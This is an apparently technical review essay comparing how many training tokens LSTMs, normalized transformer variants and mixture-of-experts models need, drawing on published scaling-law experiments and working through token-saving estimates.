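In the summer of 2017, Merity, Keskar and Socher reached perplexities of 57.3 on Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2 with an ordinary three-layer LSTM (*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*). Most of their methods helped the network learn more from a small amount of text. They applied dropout to the recurrent weights at a rate of 0.5. They also varied the length of the passages used for backpropagation. If every passage is ten words long, every tenth word comes first in its passage on every pass through the text, so the network never learns from those words how to use earlier context.

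Training ran for 750 passes over the Penn Treebank's 923,000 words of unique text, or about 690 million processed words. Researchers kept training this way for years, and *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) describes about 400 passes over the same collection.

These records show how well an LSTM can perform when trained on a million words. Both 2017 comparisons were with other recurrent networks, so they don't establish that a transformer would have needed more data to do as well.

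In 2019, Zihang Dai and colleagues introduced Transformer-XL. Earlier transformers had processed text in separate segments, so the first tokens of each segment had almost no context. Transformer-XL keeps the vectors from the previous segment so that the current one can attend to them, and it encodes the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. It reached a perplexity of 54.5 on the Penn Treebank, about level with the best LSTM variant of the time. On WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words, a version with 151 million parameters reached 24.0, while a quasi-recurrent network of the same size, a close relative of the LSTM, had reached 33.0. The training methods differed, so architecture may not explain the whole difference, but the transformer's lead was clearly wider on the larger collection.

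### The gap opens late in the passage

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with the same 1,024-token context. They plotted the loss at each position in the context for three pairs of models. The smallest pair had 400,000 parameters each, and the largest had 200 and 300 million. The LSTMs matched the transformers on the first tokens, but their loss stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' loss kept falling through the whole context. More than 90% of the positions come after that point, so the average loss depends mostly on them.

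The averages follow smooth curves. Chilkuri and colleagues give a formula for the LSTM curve that we can compare with the one Kaplan and colleagues fitted to transformers. N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings.

LSTM loss = (7.45 × 10^14 / N)^0.071

transformer loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

At 100 million parameters, the formulas give a loss of 3.08 for the LSTM and 2.83 for the transformer. An LSTM would need about 320 million parameters to match that transformer, and 2.3 million to match a transformer with one million. The transformer's advantage in parameter efficiency therefore grows slowly with model size.

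Estimating a token saving from the same experiment is harder. The standard run processed 131 billion tokens, about six passes over the collection. According to the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their training curves, a transformer with 100 million parameters would reach the LSTM's loss of 3.08 after about 17 billion tokens, roughly an eighth as many. That ratio overstates the saving, because the LSTM was close to the best loss it could reach at that size, where further training achieves little. If its training curve had the same shape as a transformer's, stopping halfway would have raised its loss by only about 0.04. Counting only unique tokens, the transformer would use about 17 billion, and the LSTM used the 22 billion in the collection.

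### A direct comparison on books

*The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark built from 158,577 books so that researchers with little hardware could compare architectures. It fixed the training time on one type of graphics card, not the number of tokens. Its results still allow an equal-token comparison because several runs trained models of nearly the same size on different amounts of text.

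Stanić and colleagues used a quasi-LSTM as their recurrent model. In a normal LSTM, the gates depend on the previous output, so the computer has to process the text one token at a time. They made the gates depend only on the current input, so the computer can calculate many of them at once. Everything else matched the transformer, including the 12 layers and the 512-token passages. The perplexities below are per byte of text, not per token.

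| Training tokens | Transformer, 111 million parameters | Quasi-LSTM, 117 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 billion | – | 2.361 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.262 | – |
| 1.9 billion | – | 2.280 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.197 | – |
| 3.9 billion | – | 2.215 |
| 4.8 billion | 2.146 | – |

The transformer would reach 2.215 after about 2.0 billion tokens, interpolating between its first two results. The quasi-LSTM took 3.9 billion, about 1.9 times as many. The ratio is nearly the same at the quasi-LSTM's 2.280, but estimating it requires extrapolating the transformer's curve to slightly fewer tokens than its shortest run.

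Stanić and colleagues conclude instead that the quasi-LSTM needs fewer tokens for the same decrease in perplexity, and they project that it would overtake the transformer at around 50,000 hours of training. Their argument depends on the quasi-LSTM's steeper curve. But the quasi-LSTM starts from a worse perplexity, where improvement comes more easily, and their fit doesn't account for the loss that no model can remove. In the range where the two curves overlap, they fall equally fast. Doubling the text lowers the quasi-LSTM from 2.280 to 2.215 and the transformer from 2.262 to 2.197, a drop of 0.065 each.

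The factor of two applies to one model size and a narrow range of text. A full LSTM, whose gates depend on its own earlier output, might do better than the simplified version.

### Does the advantage grow with scale?

If two architectures improve equally fast as text is added, one always needs the same multiple of the other's tokens to perform as well. If one improves faster, that multiple keeps growing. Researchers call this growing advantage a scale-dependent gain. In a scaling law, it comes from a difference in the exponent, while a fixed advantage comes from a difference in the constant in front.

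Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu argued in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that a better architecture gives a fixed advantage, not one that grows with data. They trained models for language, translation, speech and images on increasing amounts of data and found that error fell as a power law. Changing the architecture moved the error curve up or down but hardly changed the exponent, which seemed to depend on the task. Because they varied the amount of data directly, their result is relevant to comparisons on equal tokens, not only on equal compute. However, their language models were LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, so the finding may not extend to transformers.

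A recent theory supports the same conclusion. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the scaling exponent for limited data from measurable properties of the text, without fitting anything to the trained models. Its predictions matched experiments with two styles of transformer on two text datasets. Nobody has yet shown that they hold for LSTMs.

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found evidence that transformers have a growing advantage over LSTMs in speech, although LSTMs were better at small sizes. They trained both architectures on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next stretch of sound. For each architecture, they found the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute (the compute-efficient frontier) and subtracted a floor of 0.306 that both seemed to share. The remaining loss fell as compute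 to the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers, so halving it took 63.5 times the compute with LSTMs and 33.7 times with transformers.

Droppo and Elibol conclude that transformers make better use of both added parameters and added data than LSTMs do. Their slopes can't separate the two effects, because parameters and data both change along the frontier. They measured the effect of data alone only for transformers, so the experiment doesn't provide an estimate of how many tokens transformers save.

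### Tiny models on web text

Gundlach and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment for language. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on web pages from C4, using the same tokenizer for both. Each run used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual compute-optimal ratio, so that every model would pass its best point on the frontier.

The transformer had the standard modern components, and the LSTM followed the recipe of Melis and colleagues with one layer and no dropout. Dropout helps when a model sees the same million words hundreds of times, but on plentiful text it raised the loss, from 5.9 to 6.5 at one small size. The team searched for the best learning rate at 11 model widths for each architecture and fitted a curve to the results.

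They then subtracted 1.9 nats, their estimate of the loss no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the frontier from 10^16 operations upwards:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap is about 77 times at the compute typical of notable models in 2017.

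Setting the two fitted losses equal gives the gap at any other scale. An LSTM trained with compute C needs about C^0.28 / 4,200 times as much compute as a transformer with the same loss. This ratio is 7 at 10^16 operations and about 360 at 1.3 × 10^22, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the compute level for 2023. It nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

The gap changes with scale, so the multiplier depends on which model has the stated compute. The figure of 360 applies to an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The same fits imply that an LSTM would need about 3,600 times the compute to match a transformer trained with that many operations.

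Little of this gap comes from improvements made to transformers after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues also trained an older style of transformer and got 74.9 × C^(−0.089). The LSTM still trails that model by a factor of about 7 at 10^16 operations and 230 at 1.3 × 10^22.

### From compute to tokens

A 360-fold gap in compute is not a 360-fold gap in text, since training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens. Suppose that both architectures train with the same number of tokens per parameter, r. Then N = D/r, and

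C ≈ 6D² / r

Tokens grow as the square root of compute, so the token saving is the square root of the compute gap. The last column below applies this conversion, which is not in the paper.

| LSTM's training compute (FLOPs) | Compute gap | Token saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 2.7 |
| 10^17 | 14 | 3.7 |
| 10^19 | 49 | 7 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 360 | 19 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the last row would compare an LSTM with 10 billion parameters trained on 208 billion tokens with a transformer with 550 million parameters trained on 11 billion tokens. The experiments cover only the table's top rows. The largest LSTM run took about 10^17 operations by the standard estimate.

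Taking the square root assumes that the transformer's advantage is divided equally between parameters and tokens, but the experiment provides no evidence of an equal split. Kaplan and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with model size at a fixed amount of training, which suggests that at least some of the growth comes from parameters.

Suppose, then, that Hestness and his co-authors were right about data, and the two architectures share the same data term B/D^β and the same floor. All of the difference would then lie in how loss falls with parameters. When each builder minimises compute, the data term makes up a fixed share of the loss above the floor, and that share is proportional to the frontier's exponent. The LSTM's share is smaller, so it needs more text to reach the same loss, by a factor of

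(0.093 / 0.067)^(1/β)

If parameters and tokens have equal exponents in the transformer's scaling law, β is 0.186 and the factor is 5.8. The factor is the same at every scale, even though the gap in compute grows without limit, because the rest of that gap comes from the LSTM's extra parameters. With a β of 0.28, as in the printed Chinchilla formula, the factor would be 3.2.

The same two compute curves are therefore compatible with a token saving that grows from 3 to 19 and with one that never changes.

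### How far to trust the curves

A single layer is unusual for a large LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues found two layers worse than one at every size they tried. Droppo and Elibol got the best results from their LSTMs with one layer for every 256 units of width. That ratio also gives one or two layers at the widths in the C4 experiment, but it would give many more at the sizes to which the curve is extended. The 360-fold figure therefore describes a very wide one-layer network that people would be unlikely to build.

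Part of the difference in slope may also come from how the models were scaled. The transformers got deeper as they got wider, while the LSTMs stayed at one layer and used most of their compute to choose among vocabulary entries. The largest LSTM has a width of 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257, so its embedding table takes up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer has 16 layers and roughly 16 million parameters outside its embedding table.

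Two other settings bias the comparison in opposite directions. In the LSTM, gradients were propagated back through only 32 tokens, so training could not directly teach it to store information for use 50 tokens later. But the text was also split into sequences of only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs stop improving after somewhat under 100 tokens of context, so sequences this short leave out most of the range in which transformers do better. Longer sequences would probably have widened the gap.

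The frontier also includes points from partway through longer runs, before the learning rate had finished falling. This affects both architectures, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that a wider tuning search at every model size might improve the LSTM's curve. Transformers have had years of such tuning. Past results on the Penn Treebank show how much tuning can matter.

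Small errors in the exponents become large ones over five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the loss at 10^16 operations fixed. Their estimate of total efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, which includes other improvements, ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, with a central estimate of 3,360-fold. If the LSTM's exponent is varied in the same way in the calculation above, the 360-fold gap ranges from 140 to 970, and the square-root token saving ranges from 12 to 31. Each fitted exponent has a statistical uncertainty of 0.001 or less, but this measures scatter around the fitted line and doesn't account for the possibility that the line bends.

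Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the small-model transformer fit gives a loss of 2.66. The printed Chinchilla formula, based on much larger models, gives 2.12 for a compute-optimal transformer. The text and tokenizers differ, so the losses are not strictly comparable, but a difference of about half a nat suggests that the small models' curve is too shallow for large ones. Nobody knows whether the LSTM's curve would also steepen at larger scales.

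The evidence that transformers outperform LSTMs is stronger than the evidence for the size of their advantage. In experiments by separate teams, the transformer's advantage in compute grew with scale in both speech and text. In the book comparison, its advantage in tokens was a factor of two and did not grow over the short range covered.

### What an equal-token test would take

A proper test would train both architectures on the same text with the same tokenizer, at several model sizes, with several amounts of text for each size. Every run would need its own learning-rate schedule. Researchers could then fit separate parameter and data terms for each architecture and estimate the token saving from the data terms.

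For a fair comparison, the LSTMs would need a number of layers suited to their size and training that backpropagates through hundreds of tokens. Contexts should be at least 1,024 tokens long, because most of the transformer's advantage appears after the first hundred tokens of context. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show which differences are not due to chance.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a grid of this kind for a redesigned recurrent network, comparing it with transformers from 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The classic LSTM is much slower to train because each step cannot start until the previous one finishes. On the graphics card that Stanić and colleagues used, a transformer of about 110 million parameters processed 55,416 tokens per second, while a simple implementation of a full LSTM with the same width and depth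 processed 1,464. At those speeds, 2.4 billion tokens take the transformer 12 hours and the LSTM 19 days. Optimised LSTM code is faster, but a grid of dozens of runs, some on hundreds of billions of tokens, would still be expensive for an architecture that few developers intend to use.

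## Did normalization and other changes inside the transformer lower token needs?

Normalization and other changes inside the transformer lowered token needs modestly. The most thorough normalization scheme, nGPT, cut the tokens a small transformer needed by a factor of about 1.3 when an independent team compared it with a strong baseline on text that never repeated. The original nGPT paper had reported factors of 4 to 20. Most of the other changes to the transformer since 2017 improve compute efficiency by a factor of less than 2, and their combined gain is smaller than their separate gains suggest. Normalization also keeps large networks from failing during training, which token ratios don't measure.

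### Keeping the numbers in range

The attention and feed-forward blocks of a transformer layer each calculate an output and add it to a running vector for the current token. Over dozens of layers the numbers in that vector can drift far from the range in which the network learns well, so the transformer keeps rescaling them. The original design used layer normalization, or LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(v) = γ × (v − μ) / σ + β

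Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in v, while γ and β are learned (this β is unrelated to the one in the scaling law). With γ = 1 and β = 0, the vectors (1, 3, 5, 7) and (100, 300, 500, 700) both become (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34).

RMSNorm, which most recent models use, skips the subtraction of the mean:

RMSNorm(v) = γ × v / √(mean of v²)

RMSNorm turns the same vector into (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53). The result still doesn't depend on the vector's original scale, and the calculation takes slightly less compute.

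### Before or after the block

The 2017 transformer normalized the running vector after each block had added its output (post-norm). Later models normalize only the copy that enters the block (pre-norm). If x is the running vector and f is the block, the two versions are

post-norm: x ← LayerNorm(x + f(x))

pre-norm: x ← x + f(LayerNorm(x))

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proved that in a post-norm network the gradients near the output are large at the start of training. Gradients determine how far each weight moves, so a high learning rate then makes training unstable. The usual remedy was warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from almost zero. Pre-norm leaves a direct path from the last layer to the first, and its gradients start at a reasonable size.

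In a German-to-English translation test, a post-norm transformer scored about 34 BLEU (a measure of translation quality; higher is better) with 4,000 steps of warm-up and 8.45 without any. With 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at one learning rate and 2.77 at double that rate. Pre-norm transformers could be trained without warm-up, and Xiong and colleagues report that they reached comparable final results in much less training time. Warm-up is still common, but pre-norm models don't need it to be precisely tuned.

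### Why better scaling can save steps

Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, explain the effect on speed with a simple example. Suppose training has to bring several errors to zero, and each step multiplies error i by

1 − ηλᵢ

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the steepness of the loss in that direction. One learning rate has to serve every direction. If the steepness ranges from 1 to 100, the best choice of η shrinks the slowest errors by 2% per step, and cutting them to a tenth takes about 115 steps. If it ranges from 1 to 10, the best choice shrinks them by 18% per step, and the same cut takes about 12. Normalization can narrow the range by keeping the inputs to different parts of the network on a similar scale. Real training is far less tidy, but the example shows how a change that adds no knowledge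 of language can speed up learning.

The number of tokens a run processes is

tokens = steps × passages per step × tokens per passage

At a fixed model size, batch size and passage length, halving the training steps halves the processed tokens. It halves the unique tokens only if the run never repeats text. The ratio of steps also doesn't show whether the network gets more from each token or from each parameter, because either improvement lets a model of the same size stop training earlier.

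### Normalizing inside attention and on both sides

Query-key normalization, or QK-norm, rescales the query and key vectors before attention compares them, so that each score depends only on the angle between the two vectors and a scaling factor. Otherwise, long vectors can produce scores so large that the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one position.

Franke and colleagues compared two normalized designs with baselines with and without QK-norm, all with about 500 million parameters. The baseline with QK-norm needed 1.4 times as many tokens as the first design, and the baseline without it needed 2.0 times as many. For the second design, the factors were 1.29 and 1.8. Dividing the larger factor by the smaller gives about 1.4 in both cases, so QK-norm alone seems to have saved roughly 30% of the tokens. This calculation is not in their paper, and it relies on averages over several training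 lengths.

How much QK-norm helps also depends on the learning rate. *SimpleGPT* (2026), which proposes another normalization method, reports that in a 1-billion-parameter model QK-norm helped only slightly at a learning rate of 0.0002 but more at 0.002. A test that adds QK-norm without raising the learning rate may therefore miss much of the benefit.

Pre-norm also has a weakness: the running vector keeps growing because every block adds to it. If the outputs were independent and of length 1, the vector would have a length of about √L after L blocks, or 7 after the 48 blocks of a 24-layer transformer. Later blocks then have to produce larger outputs to have the same effect. Normalizing each block's output as well, before the addition, limits the problem. Researchers have studied this layout under the names Sandwich Norm (2021) and Peri-LN (2025).

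### nGPT puts every vector on a sphere

Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, went much further. They removed the usual normalization layers and kept nearly everything at length 1: the token embeddings, the running vector, and the rows or columns of the weight matrices, which training rescales after every step. All these vectors then lie on the surface of a sphere with many dimensions. A block proposes a point h′ on the sphere, and the running vector h moves part of the way towards it:

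h ← Norm(h + α(h′ − h))

Norm rescales the result to length 1, and α is a learned step size for each dimension. In trained networks, the average step was about 20% to 37% of the way.

Using unit vectors also limits the scores the network can produce, because the dot product of two unit vectors lies between −1 and 1. If the network used these products directly as scores for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it could not give any token a probability above about 0.02%. nGPT therefore learns a multiplier for each token's score, along with similar multipliers inside the blocks.

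Loshchilov and colleagues trained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. With passages of 4,000 tokens, the larger nGPT model needed 20,000 steps to reach the loss that the baseline reached after 200,000 steps, or about 400 billion tokens. nGPT needed about 4 times fewer tokens with 1,000-token passages, 10 times fewer with 4,000 and 20 times fewer with 8,000. Each nGPT step took 80% longer at 4,000 tokens, so the tenfold saving in tokens reduced training time 5.6-fold.

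These savings are in processed tokens, and both models used the same amount of unique text. The training collection, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, so the baseline went through it about 44 times and nGPT four or five times.

### How much of the saving survived

The numerical format explains part of the original result. Loshchilov and colleagues noted when they released their code that storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 hurt the baseline much more than nGPT. An open-source reproduction by JoeLi12345 (2025), also called *nGPT*, used 32 bits. Its nGPT losses closely matched the paper's, but the baseline improved, and the saving fell to between 1.5 and 2 times at a context length of 1,000 tokens and about 4 times at 4,000. The shorter training runs may also account for some of the drop, since the saving grows with training length and these runs stopped at around 200 billion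 tokens, half as many as the paper's longest.

The factors of 1.8 and 1.29 come from Franke and colleagues' tests of nGPT on SlimPajama, a collection of about 627 billion tokens, with no text repeated. They were promoting a rival design, anGPT, which replaces nGPT's exact rescaling of the running vector after each update with an approximate factor that takes less compute. But they searched for good nGPT settings separately, and their code reproduced the original nGPT code's losses in a short run. They suggest that the remaining gap could come from the text, training length, settings or software.

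In the largest test, two of nGPT's inventors, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026, *Training nGPT*), normalized a mixture-of-experts model that combines attention with recurrent layers. The model has 30 billion total parameters, 3.2 billion of them active, and was trained on a trillion tokens. The normalized version reached the baseline's final loss with about half as many tokens.

| Test | Parameters | Passage length | Repetition of text | Factor by which tokens fall |
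|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loshchilov and colleagues | 0.5 and 1 billion | 1,000 / 4,000 / 8,000 | Up to about 50 passes | 4 / 10 / 20 |
| JoeLi12345 | 0.5 billion | 1,000 / 4,000 | About 22 passes | 1.5–2 / 4 |
| Franke and colleagues, baseline without QK-norm | 0.5 billion | 2,000 | None | 1.8 |
| The same, baseline with QK-norm | 0.5 billion | 2,000 | None | 1.29 |
| Loshchilov and Ginsburg | 30 billion total | 8,000 | About 2 passes | 2 |

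Loshchilov and Ginsburg changed the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule as well as normalization, so the last factor measures their combined effect. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, one optimizer setting saved 15% to 20% of the tokens. If it did the same at 30 billion, the other changes would save about 40%, a factor of 1.6 or 1.7.

Their collection also had only about 500 billion unique tokens, so much of what the normalized model saved was repeated text, which they note is worth less than fresh text. Repetition can't explain the whole gain, because the smaller models trained on 88 to 310 billion tokens without repeating any, and normalization lowered their validation loss by a similar 2.6% to 3.4%.

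Someone minimising compute would save less text than these fixed-size comparisons suggest. Franke and colleagues fitted curves for the compute-optimal number of training tokens for anGPT and their baseline. The two curves differ by less than 1% at 10^20 operations, though the uncertainty around both is wide. In terms of the k and m used earlier, this means normalization makes parameters and tokens more effective by about the same factor, so the tokens needed fall only by the square root of the compute gain. The loss curves of the two designs had nearly the same exponent, so there is no sign that the advantage grows with compute.

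### Transformers without normalization

Jiachen Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to replace normalization layers with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each number separately:

DyT(x) = γ × tanh(αx)

Dynamic Tanh replaces normalization layers with an S-shaped curve, because trained normalization layers often behave like one. It is meant to save running time, since it doesn't need to calculate a mean or a standard deviation. When Franke and colleagues tried it in a 500-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, it performed much worse than ordinary normalization, even after they tuned the learning rate. At that size, at least, it would raise the number of tokens needed.

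### The parts tested one at a time

To measure what each standard component contributes, Gundlach and colleagues changed one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and recorded the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The components included rotary encoding, which turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that their product reflects the distance between tokens. They also included SwiGLU, a feed-forward design in which one set of values controls how much of another passes through.

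| Change | Gain in compute |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, both before the block | 1.09 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of the older GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

These gains roughly equal token savings because the versions are nearly the same size. Pre-norm's factor of 1.87 means about 47% fewer tokens. But the networks were tiny, and a loss of 5.3, or a perplexity of about 200, indicates very poor prediction.

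Estimates of the gain from rotary encoding vary. Gundlach and colleagues report that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) puts it at 1.7, and they also cite an earlier estimate of 1.1 to 1.3. They expect the gain to depend on passage length. Sanderson and colleagues separate advances that work at any scale from those that need a lot of compute, and suggest that major transitions such as the one from LSTMs to transformers may belong to the second kind.

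Gundlach and colleagues then reverted four components at once to build an old-style transformer. Based on the product of the components' separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured factor was 1.33. When they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the measured gain was again smaller than predicted, at 7.9 rather than 21.7. They suggest that modern components are adapted to one another, so removing one hurts efficiency more than adding it originally helped.

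The size of the shortfall depends on the method. The factors of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, but individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9. By the second method, the four transformer components together achieve three quarters of what their separate gains predict, and the gain over the LSTM falls even further short.

The scaling curves of the old-style and modern transformers are nearly parallel, with exponents of −0.089 and −0.093. Extending them to 1.3 × 10^22 operations gives the modern version an advantage of roughly a factor of 2, but the rounding of the exponents alone allows anything from about 1 to 3.

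Optimizers, which turn gradients into changes to the weights, can save tokens without any change to the architecture. In the same small transformer, gradient descent with momentum, an older method that carries part of each change over to the next step, needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW. NanoGPT Speedrun notes reposted by Trendshift describe reaching the same target loss with 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, but that run used QK-norm and many other changes as well as a newer optimizer, Muon.

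### Changes that did not transfer

Researchers have proposed many other modifications, usually with experiments in which the new version performs better. Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested more than 40 of them in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) and found that many did not improve performance. One possible reason is that a modification helps only in the setting where its inventors tested it.

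Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each change on the same 23 billion tokens and compared average scores on 12 tests. Six changes scored above the range of random variation, six below it and seven within it. With 19 comparisons, some changes will look good by luck. Only two improvements remained after a correction for this, and one of those changes failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

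QK-norm and Sandwich Norm each added about 0.5 percentage points at the smaller model size. At the larger size, QK-norm added 1.4 points and Sandwich Norm added 1.0. Neither method's gains were statistically significant after the correction, but the shared learning rate of 0.0003 was near the low end of the range in *SimpleGPT*, and QK-norm helps little at that end. The experiment compared models at equal token counts, but it can't show how many tokens either method saves, because it trained each model size on only one amount of text.

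Whether a change helps or hurts can depend on the rest of the network. Zhao and colleagues found that squared ReLU, a simpler activation, scored slightly better than SwiGLU. Loshchilov and Ginsburg found the opposite in nGPT, where SwiGLU lowered training loss by up to 1%. They estimate that this could speed up pretraining by 20% to 25%. The two teams also used different measures, which can disagree. In Zhao's experiment, replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. Token savings calculated from loss alone could therefore be a very poor guide to test scores.

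### Runs that would otherwise fail

A token ratio can be calculated only if both networks reach the same loss, so there is no ratio if one breaks down during training. Gundlach and colleagues point out that changes such as RMSNorm save little compute but make training noticeably more stable and reliable. Their 3.6-million-parameter network was too small to reveal the problems that appear in deep networks.

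HybridNorm, which normalizes before the attention block and after the feed-forward block, was the modification that failed at 3 billion parameters in Zhao's experiment. With 24 layers and 1.2 billion parameters, it trained well and beat the baseline. With 28 layers and 3 billion parameters, training broke down in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of post-norm to let variation build up with depth. They did not adjust the settings, so a lower learning rate might have prevented the failures.

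*A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a method that stabilises post-norm transformers and gives better results than pre-norm. If that result holds for large language models, pre-norm's main advantage is that it makes training easier, and it may not help models learn more from the same text.

A stable network can tolerate a higher learning rate, so it may learn faster from each batch and need fewer tokens. QK-norm's larger benefit at high learning rates fits this explanation. Stability's other benefits are harder to measure in tokens. A failed run wastes compute, but the developer can train on the same text again. Stability reduces the need for text mainly by making larger models practical, since they need fewer tokens to reach the same loss. Experiments that compare networks of equal size don't measure that saving.

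## Does mixture-of-experts save text or only compute?

A mixture-of-experts model needs less text than a dense model (one that uses all its weights on every token) when both use the same computation per token. In the cleanest published test, it needed about a third as many tokens. But it needs more text than a dense model with the same total number of weights, 1.6 to 3.5 times as much in one set of experiments. Developers who minimise compute seem to train on about as many tokens as before, so they save almost nothing but compute.

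### How a router chooses experts

In a standard transformer layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds their outputs, each weighted by its probability:

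y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

If four experts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and k is 2, the output is 0.5 times the first expert's result plus 0.3 times the second's. The model doesn't run the other two experts. Training can't adjust the selection smoothly, because each expert is either selected or not, but it can still adjust the router through the probabilities that multiply the outputs.

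Without some correction, a router tends to send nearly every token to a few experts. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, watched this happen in the first layer of a test model: one expert received all the tokens at first, a second gradually took a share, and the rest stayed almost unused. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = w × n × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and w is a small weight, often 0.01. If four experts are used equally, n × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ is 1. If one expert gets every token with probability 1, the value is 4.

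### Counting the parameters

A transformer layer of width d has about 4d² weights in its attention block and 8d² in its feed-forward network. A dense model with 32 layers of width 2,048 therefore has 12 × 2,048² × 32 weights, or 1.6 billion, excluding embeddings.

Replacing each feed-forward network with eight experts of the same size increases the feed-forward weights from 8d² to 64d² per layer and brings the total to 9.1 billion parameters. Because each token goes to only one expert, the active parameters stay at 1.6 billion, plus about half a million for the routers. The total grows by a factor of 5.7 rather than 8 because the attention weights don't grow.

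Developers can also split each expert in a layer into smaller ones. If a layer has eight experts and runs one at a time, splitting each into eight and running eight of the resulting 64 keeps the total and active parameter counts the same, but raises the number of possible combinations from 8 to 4.4 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues found that moving from 8 experts to 32 smaller ones raised scores on two tests by around 10%, while moving from 32 to 64 added only 1% to 2%.

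### The same active parameters

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) compared T5-Base, a dense model with 223 million parameters, with sparse versions that did the same computation per token. T5-Base took 450,000 steps to reach a loss that a version with 64 experts reached in 60,000, so the sparse model needed 7.5 times fewer tokens. In a second experiment, on 101 languages, the average factor was 5. These models learned to fill gaps in a text rather than predict the next token, so the factors may not carry over to ordinary language models.

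Muennighoff and colleagues compared a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and a sparse model with 1.3 billion active parameters and 6.9 billion in total on next-token prediction. They trained both on 130 billion tokens with otherwise identical settings. The sparse model matched the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens, but this took about half the time, because handling the extra weights slowed it to 23,600 tokens per second on each processor, compared with 37,500 for the dense model.

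*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 168 models, each trained on 130 billion tokens, with up to 512 experts per layer. Experts lowered the loss at every model size, but by less in larger models. The fit for the best routing method implies that 128 experts make a model with 15 million active parameters perform like a dense model 8 times as large. At 1.3 billion active parameters the factor would be only 3.6, and at about 937 billion the benefit would disappear.

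That last prediction is doubtful, because every model in the study trained on the same amount of text, 130 billion tokens, which would leave a model with hundreds of billions of active parameters badly undertrained. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares the variables in five earlier scaling laws, and only the one from Clark and colleagues has no term for training tokens. Clark and colleagues expected the cutoff to rise with more training. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) found that the gap between sparse and dense models widens with scale when each model gets the best number of tokens for its budget.

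### The same total parameters

In all these tests the sparse model stored several times as many weights as the dense one. If both store the same number, the dense model has the advantage. After 100,000 training steps on the same number of tokens, a Switch Transformer with 7.4 billion parameters had a loss of about 1.55, practically the same as a dense model with a tenth as many parameters (739 million).

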